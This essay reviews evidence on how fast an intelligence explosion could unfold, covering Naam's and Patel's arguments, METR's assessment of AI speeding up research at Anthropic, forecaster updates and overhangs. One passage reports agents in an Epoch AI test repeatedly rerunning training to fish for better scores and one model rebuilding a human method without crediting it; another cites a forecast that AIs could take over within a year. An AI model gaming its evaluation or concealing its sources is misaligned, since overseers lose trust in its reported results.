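*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a less favourable reading of the evidence by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each further unit of it costs more in research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. In the model, that means β is above zero, as it is in every row of the table except the first. To rule out acceleration, they would have to show that β is at least as large as λ.

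### Naam's objections and Patel's case

The strongest recent objection to the third premise comes from Naam (2026), who argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a loop sustains itself when each gain leads to another of the same size, then a loop five to ten times too weak returns only a tenth to a fifth of each gain. All later rounds together would add between 11% and 25% to the original improvement, and the process would die out.

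Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, gives several reasons for thinking the loop is weak. According to OpenAI's own data, AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Companies have had to spend exponentially more on compute and other resources to keep up the current pace, so some of AI's help may go into keeping progress from slowing. Naam also sees no sign yet of runaway acceleration. In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. If he is right, λ in the growth model is low, which would greatly weaken any argument that starts from millions of copies.

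If Naam is right, the loop is far weaker than Ho and Whitfill's estimates imply. The disagreement may arise partly because the analyses concern different stages of automation. Naam draws on what AI contributes to research today, while Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation, provided no other bottleneck appeared. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Naam allows that better data could change his conclusion, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

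One reply is that even a weak feedback loop could follow a very large initial increase in research effort. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines going from a few hundred researchers at a leading company to the equivalent of 100 million. He argues that since much slower growth in research effort kept progress going in the past, it would be a strange coincidence if a sudden millionfold increase were only just enough to do the same. Davidson also thinks progress could be ten times as fast for a while, even if it later fizzled out. These arguments make a burst of progress more believable whether or not λ exceeds β, though it might end well before superintelligence.

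The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares AI research with mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In mathematics, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel grants that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. That seriously limits its use to mathematicians, who want to understand their subject. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe produces a better model, so an AI that could try thousands of ideas and combine results from neighbouring fields would be enormously useful to them. A researcher Patel quotes believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

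One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in defining a good measure of intelligence that an AI can't satisfy by cheating. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers already have such measures. They can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. When researchers find a better way for models to learn, it usually helps with other tasks too. The transformer's inventors built it for translation, and it turned out to be good at writing text and generating images as well.

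Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel cited a study he ran with a student, Jerry Han, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to create artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do that without being experts in anything else. If this is right, an AI good only at machine learning could still produce models that are better at many other things.

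Patel's comparison supports the first premise better than the fourth. A computer can often check a finished proof quickly, so an AI can try an enormous number of approaches in a day. But testing whether a new recipe produces a better model generally requires training a model with it. Even with a clear measure of success, the result may take weeks. Even in mathematics, the Millennium Prize problem took AI 88 hours, more than three and a half days.

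Patel expects automated research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, but he doesn't forecast a takeoff in hours. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Neither of them estimates the chance of this happening overnight.

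### Training runs

The slowest part of the self-improvement loop today is probably the training run, which takes three months or more. Davidson argues that this may matter less than it seems, partly because many improvements don't need a new model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with some further training, often takes less than 1% of the original compute. Better instructions and tools often need no training at all.

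Second, a company can trade some quality for speed. Suppose its AI researchers make training 10,000 times as efficient. The company could train for three months and get the full gain, or train for one month and still get a model as good as one that would previously have needed 3,333 times the compute of the old run.

We can extend this trade to a single night. A twelve-hour run is about 180 times shorter than a three-month run, so a company that already had a 10,000-fold gain could finish training by morning and still be more than 50 times ahead. Training a much better model overnight therefore isn't impossible. But at the rate Davidson quotes, a 10,000-fold gain is ten years of progress, and the AI researchers would have to find and test all of it before that night began. The calculation also assumes that a company can shorten a training run as much as it likes, although some steps have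 to follow one another.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that training runs and experiments could keep getting shorter as algorithms improve, allowing progress to keep accelerating. Ord accepts that they could become much shorter but thinks it very unlikely that their length could approach zero. He calls the time taken by one cycle of self-improvement the "generation time". If there is a minimum generation time, the curve can never become vertical, however much each cycle achieves.

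In the earlier example, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, ten doublings took about ten months. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first four are unaffected, but the last six take six months instead of a little over two, and the total rises to nearly fourteen months. More importantly, no doubling happens in a few days anymore. A company could partly make up for this by putting more improvements into each round, and a single new model might then be a very large advance, but the company's overall progress would still come in monthly steps.

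### Compute for experiments

Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to very fast progress. Researchers often can't tell in advance which ideas will work, and a large experiment can occupy many computers for weeks or months. Adding AI researchers doesn't add computers, so if every useful idea needed a large experiment, a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

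Aschenbrenner strongly expects an intelligence explosion but reaches the same conclusion about its speed. A million times as many researchers won't make research a million times as fast, so he expects progress at perhaps ten times the current pace, "not an overnight intelligence explosion". At that pace, twelve hours would bring five days of ordinary progress. Ten years of progress in twelve hours would require about 7,300 times the current pace.

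He has good reasons to think a tenfold increase is possible. The first transformer needed only eight GPUs for a few days, so small experiments can lead to major discoveries. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of months checking an experiment before running it, and his colleagues thought that avoiding bugs and badly chosen experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. As models become more efficient to train and run, the same computers could also run more experiments.

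Aschenbrenner credits the best counterargument to a friend, James Bradbury, who pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research yet contribute little to the leading companies' progress. The comparison is imperfect because academics have much less compute and can't see the companies' code, but it does suggest that extra researchers achieve less when they lack the means to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues, however, think progress would slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth as many researchers. Both may be true, since losing researchers could slow progress a great deal even if adding millions of them helped much less.

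The data are limited and don't settle the question. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone appears impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It may be possible if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but nobody knows how well this will work as full-sized models grow.

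An analysis of *AI 2027*, *When Decades Become Days*, shows how much would have to improve for research to go thousands of times as fast. By the end of that scenario, AI has made research 2,500 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. One way to get there would be for AI to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each one, avoid the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the compute:

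10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500

In *AI 2027*, research eventually moves fast enough to make more than three years of progress in a twelve-hour night. But it reaches that speed only once superintelligence has arrived, after months of smaller speed-ups, so that speed can't explain how the first superintelligence could appear overnight.

### Practice in the real world

Some of the tasks a superintelligence would have to master are hard to practise inside a data centre. *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo rented a car park in San Francisco for idle cars, and when many of them gathered there at night, they kept honking at one another. The developers don't seem to have expected this, and they found out only by putting a large number of cars on real streets.

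Companies have concentrated on AI that can write code and do AI research, hoping that general superintelligence will soon follow. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed suspects that it won't, because an AI can get good at solving problems only by working on them, and many problems can be discovered only through slow contact with the world. If he is right, AI research could become extremely fast while AI's ability in business, politics or medicine improved much more slowly.

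Chan and colleagues make a more limited version of this point. AI has recently improved quickly at mathematics and coding because models can try a problem, check the answer and learn from the result. AI research may also be suited to this, but progress in biology might depend on slower and more expensive experiments. How much this delays superintelligence depends on how widely the skills that AI learns in a data centre carry over. Patel's transformer example suggests that they might carry over quite widely. But an AI with general learning ability doesn't automatically know the facts about a particular cell or company, and may still have to gather them.

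An AI could redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, thousands of times in a night. In Ord's examples, each round of improvement takes seconds for scaffolds, months for ways to train a model from scratch, and decades for the machines that make computer chips. But Ord expects the gains from better scaffolds to run out soon if the model inside stays the same, because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research.

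## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

The most direct measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in a twelve-hour night as it used to make in a full day.

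### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

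The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval comes from one way of analysing the data, and the other ways METR tried gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that scores were rising "around twice" as fast, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

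The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration may not have happened.

The apparent acceleration could be a real change of pace or one unusually large jump by Anthropic. In spring 2026, the company finished Mythos Preview, a model that scored far above its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. But Anthropic's newer internal models continue the faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, suggests two ordinary explanations for it. Mythos may have used more compute than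 the trend would predict, in which case later models might return to a slower pace, or Anthropic may tune its models to its own tests. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration since October 2025. Tuning is harder to rule out, because most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be:

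1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

METR calls this share substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. So the doubling happened while people still chose and directed most of the important work.

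Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are very important for assessing a fast takeoff. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers can't verify that finding. METR acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future because it criticised the redactions, and that one member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

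The secrecy seems to have hidden some of the acceleration. In a public document in August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version stated this with less confidence, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its figures.

The tests are also becoming less informative. A test can't measure further improvement once models get nearly everything right, and METR notes that Anthropic's tests are approaching that point. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research skills are also rising fast and becoming harder to measure. If progress speeds up again, the same tests may show less of it.

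### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A company whose progress has doubled may have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a post about the report, Ajeya Cotra estimates, in several steps, that the doubling corresponds to about ten times as much research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

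Cotra assumes that AI's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. She also assumes that training compute is still growing at its old rate, so better software has to supply all the extra progress. Suppose compute and software each used to provide one doubling a year, for two in total. Twice the progress means four doublings a year. Compute still provides one, so software has to provide three, which is three times its old rate. If software already accounted for two-thirds of the old progress, 2.5 times its old rate is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

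To improve the software, researchers need labour and they need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, and uses a standard formula from economics called a Cobb–Douglas function:

rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling software progress requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

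Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Companies used to make up for this by hiring people and buying compute. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the number of people still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps ten. This means it is as if everyone at Anthropic had ten working days for each day that passes outside. That is usually a bigger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

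Small errors at the start of this calculation become large ones at the end. The table repeats the calculation for several of METR's figures, assuming that compute and software contributed equally in the past. It leaves out the final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Starting figure from METR | Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of its analyses | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
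| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| AI's share of the main estimate | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 times |
| Highest of its analyses | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times |

The result also depends heavily on the formula's equal weights. To triple software progress, a company would need about five times the labour if labour had 70% of the weight, and about 39 times if it had 30%.

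Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. This gives her figure some support, but staff reports have been a poor guide before. In the spring, Anthropic employees' reports suggested a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that AI was as useful as having everyone think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, and called that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

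Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, and says a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Whether it does depends on how AI's gains compare with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and we can't learn that from one measurement of the current pace.

Her formula also gives a reason to doubt an overnight takeoff. Fitting ten years of software progress into twelve hours would mean going 7,300 times as fast as normal. With the same compute for experiments, a company would need 7,300², or more than 50 million, times the labour to do that, even if ideas never got harder to find. Very clever AI might learn far more from each experiment, in which case the formula would no longer apply. But anyone who uses the formula to infer a tenfold gain in labour today should also accept that further gains in speed would require enormous amounts of labour.

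### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic publishes much larger numbers. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts quantity and ignores quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, now writes more than 80% of the code the company adopts. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also regularly tests how much new models can speed up a piece of training code. Its best model made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

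If the company's overall progress has only doubled, other parts of the work must be limiting the effect of such large gains in single tasks, so a figure for the research work as a whole is more useful. Anthropic reports that the share of research work AI does with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Suppose these shares measure the time people would have spent on the work. If the 26% now took them no time and nothing else changed, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. For the tenfold gain that Cotra infers, they would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. This is possible, since AI helps with that part too, but it is a lot to expect when the AI still needs closer supervision there.

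A success rate like Claude's 76% on the hardest coding tasks can save a researcher a lot of time, since they can discard the failures and do those tasks by hand. It is much less useful when the AI works all night without anyone checking. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and each succeeds 76% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 6% of the time, unless the AI notices its failures and tries again. But Claude's success rate on these tasks has risen so quickly that it may not be a limit for long.

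### Whole projects without human help

To see whether AI can do research by itself, two groups gave agents entire projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent technique developed by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had seen the paper about that technique. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

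Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains from repeated runs. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and both models acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the results.

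Newer models also fell short, even though the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried the same and stopped after several failed experiments. So coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

The test is a problem for Patel's argument for fast progress, which is that AI companies mainly need AI that can try many ideas against a clear measure of success. Epoch AI's agents had such a measure, but inflating the score was easier for them than improving the model. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their result also comes from a single technique.

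*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no fixed measure of success. The questions were the central ones in two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but had not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference, and gave one a two and the other a one on a scale of one to six.

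The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments with hardly any help. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' failures were mostly in judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of looking for a better approach.

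A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all of the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on such open-ended research rather than on steadily raising a known score.

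Newer models do better on the more ordinary work of a research organisation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average.

These failures are compatible with METR's doubling. The two project tests used models older than Anthropic's best internal ones. Also, an agent that is good at engineering but bad at choosing what to investigate can save an experienced researcher weeks if the researcher chooses the question and checks the answer. But as long as someone has to do that, research can't go much faster than that person can work, and little of it will happen while they sleep.

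### How forecasters changed their minds

METR's findings surprised many people who professionally study how AI affects the pace of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The change was larger at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In forecasts the group had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

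Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Nine months earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), from the same group, had compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised in July to about 75%. For instance, the scenario had predicted a score of 85% on one widely used programming test by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. AI's contribution to AI research was behind, but by November Lifland and colleagues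 thought it was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

They reached their new dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. An estimate based on the level of automation that Anthropic reports gives late 2027, and one based on staff estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's main model gives the earliest date, February 2027. They ran it many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those runs, a superhuman AI researcher typically arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

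The methods support one another less than they seem to, because several start from METR's estimate, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single influence on their forecasts. The February date also comes from unusual runs of a model that had assigned today's situation a very low probability, and Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why it was so far off. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

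Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued for years that takeoff would be gradual, also gave a forecast in November. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover might not require superintelligence. The forecast also doesn't imply that superintelligence would arrive overnight, since gradual progress can still become dangerous within a year.

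Others changed their minds less. Mowshowitz, who puts the odds of superintelligence in 2027 a little below even, worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He thinks those who were surprised should have paid more attention to what the companies had been saying. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 in the document that accompanied its Opus 5.5 model. Naam remains more sceptical. If he is right that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, AI could double the pace of research once without causing any further acceleration.

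### How sudden this makes a takeoff

The measurements make a takeoff of months easier to believe. Progress at Anthropic has sped up, probably mainly because of AI, so the loop Good described now noticeably affects at least one company's results. METR also found no obvious obstacle in the coming year. The resulting forecasts still describe a process that takes about a year or two. In February, Kokotajlo expected about one year between AI that can do all of a company's coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. A simple model of Davidson's that the group used in November gives around a year to superintelligence, but only if software improvements alone can drive an intelligence explosion.

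We can also extrapolate the recent acceleration very crudely. Suppose AI really did speed up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The extra progress due to AI then grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7 of the old pace. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as the old pace in May 2027 and nearly ten times as fast in November 2027. A twelve-hour night would then bring just under five days of progress at the old pace. That would transform AI research within a year, but no single night would matter very much. A takeoff of hours by the end of 2027 would require a far steeper acceleration than we have seen so far.

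The evidence better supports the idea that a takeoff could surprise people. Only months before METR reported the current speed-up, some of the best-informed forecasters outside the companies had given it less than a 4% chance. They could not see the internal models that made the change clear. The companies' public statements had also suggested a speed-up, but many people discounted them, perhaps because the companies benefit from sounding impressive.

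Measuring the pace of progress also takes time. METR had a full year of scores from the period of faster progress, and its confidence interval for the speedup still runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Its staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on an assessment. Eleven weeks bring about five months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, but they would bring more than two years' worth at ten times the old pace, and a similar assessment would be well out of date by the time it was finished.

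## Unused capability and sudden jumps

AI could also leap ahead without doing any research on itself, if someone found a way to use an overhang, which is a stock of unused capability. The overhang can be in hardware, because a company that has just trained a model can run a great many copies of it on chips it already owns. It can be in technique, if a better method would get far more out of the same chips. It can also be in elicitation, the ways people get a model to show what it can do, if the model already has an ability that nobody has asked for in the right way.

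### Chips that are already installed

Davidson's hundred million overnight researchers ran on the machines that had trained a hypothetical model with 10³² operations. Today's models are far smaller. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of this figure on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company gets 40% of that in practice, the two figures fit together:

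25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about four months

When the training run ends, the chips are free to run the finished model. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an H100 rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. If the new model needs about as much computing as GPT-5, the company can start 250,000 copies that evening for $50,000 an hour. Over a twelve-hour night, they would do three million hours of work, as much as one person working full-time would do in 1,500 years.

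This number is rough because it is the product of two guesses, and a larger model would need more hardware per copy. Like Sable's sixteen thousand years, it also overstates what the copies could achieve together.

AI companies already run huge numbers of copies of their current models. A company that replaces these with a slightly better model gets slightly better workers, but not more of them. The change is sudden only if the new model can do a job that no earlier model could do at all. Then the company can use its installed chips to go from zero to hundreds of thousands of AI workers in that job in an evening. This hasn't happened in AI research so far, because AI has been taking over the work one task at a time.

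Companies have already worked through one overhang of this kind, in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that companies had enough chips for about thirty times as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI had used for its model o3. They were short of good practice tasks, but were quickly making more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when this sort of training became important. That is a big change, but it was spread over two years. Companies had to build the practice tasks gradually, so they couldn't use all the spare chips at once.

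### Better methods for the same chips

A better training method has the same effect as buying more chips, but it works as soon as people know about it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. The older standard estimate was a threefold reduction each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a reduction of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025.

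If that is right, a model that took four months to train on 25,000 chips would, a year later, take only two to seven days on the same chips. This would remove much of the delay of long training runs, but only for a company catching up to a level that another has already reached. A company at the frontier generally uses the savings to train a stronger model.

The savings have usually come in small steps. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits one important design, in which only part of the model works on each word, with making training two or three times as efficient. It credits five other changes together with less than a factor of 1.5, and allows another factor of two for tricks that earlier analyses had missed. Multiplied together, these gains are at most ninefold. A company that learned all of the improvements in one day would make a real jump, but the field found them over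 years.

Running a model has become cheaper too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. The rate of decline varies a lot with the test and the level of performance. Estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year, on one mathematics competition, to a thousandfold.

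A 13-fold annual fall in prices comes to about a third of one per cent over a single night, but falling prices matter more for what happens after a breakthrough. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a level of ability, at 75-fold a year, and that the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. So a new ability tends to start out expensive, which limits how many copies anyone can afford to run. A fixed budget then buys twice as many copies about every two months at first. This makes the hardware overhang less abrupt than in the example of 250,000 copies. But some of the early fall may come from companies charging a premium and then dropping it. A company doesn't pay its own premium, so its internal costs could start lower and fall less steeply than its prices.

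Kaplan's disclosure also bears on who could make a jump. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

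The main safety duties in California's and New York's laws begin at 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has asked since June for a limit ten times lower. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worries that plans for monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous projects. Nesov answers that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that the strongest ones may well have used more computation. Even so, quite a few organisations must own enough hardware to train a model like most of Anthropic's, and lack only the methods. For them, Anthropic's unpublished research is a technique overhang, and a leak or theft could give them the missing methods in an afternoon. This also helps explain why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report.

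### Abilities nobody has asked for

The best-known example of an elicitation overhang comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), in which Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a language model a set of arithmetic word problems. The model solved 18% of them, and 79% when they added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. They hadn't trained the model any further, and anyone with access to it could have typed those words earlier.

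Training can also bring out hidden ability, but it is then hard to tell how much of that ability the model already had. 机器之心 compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o1, which predicted ordinary text equally well. GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index, and o1 scored 142.5. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gap. It may have taught o1 new skills, or mostly taught it to use what it had learned from text.

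OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 look at first like an enormous elicitation overhang. The company published 722 papers about 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions to special cases. A computer has checked complete proofs for 42%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so getting them took no special skill in prompting. Each result took, on average, about three hours of the computing behind ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

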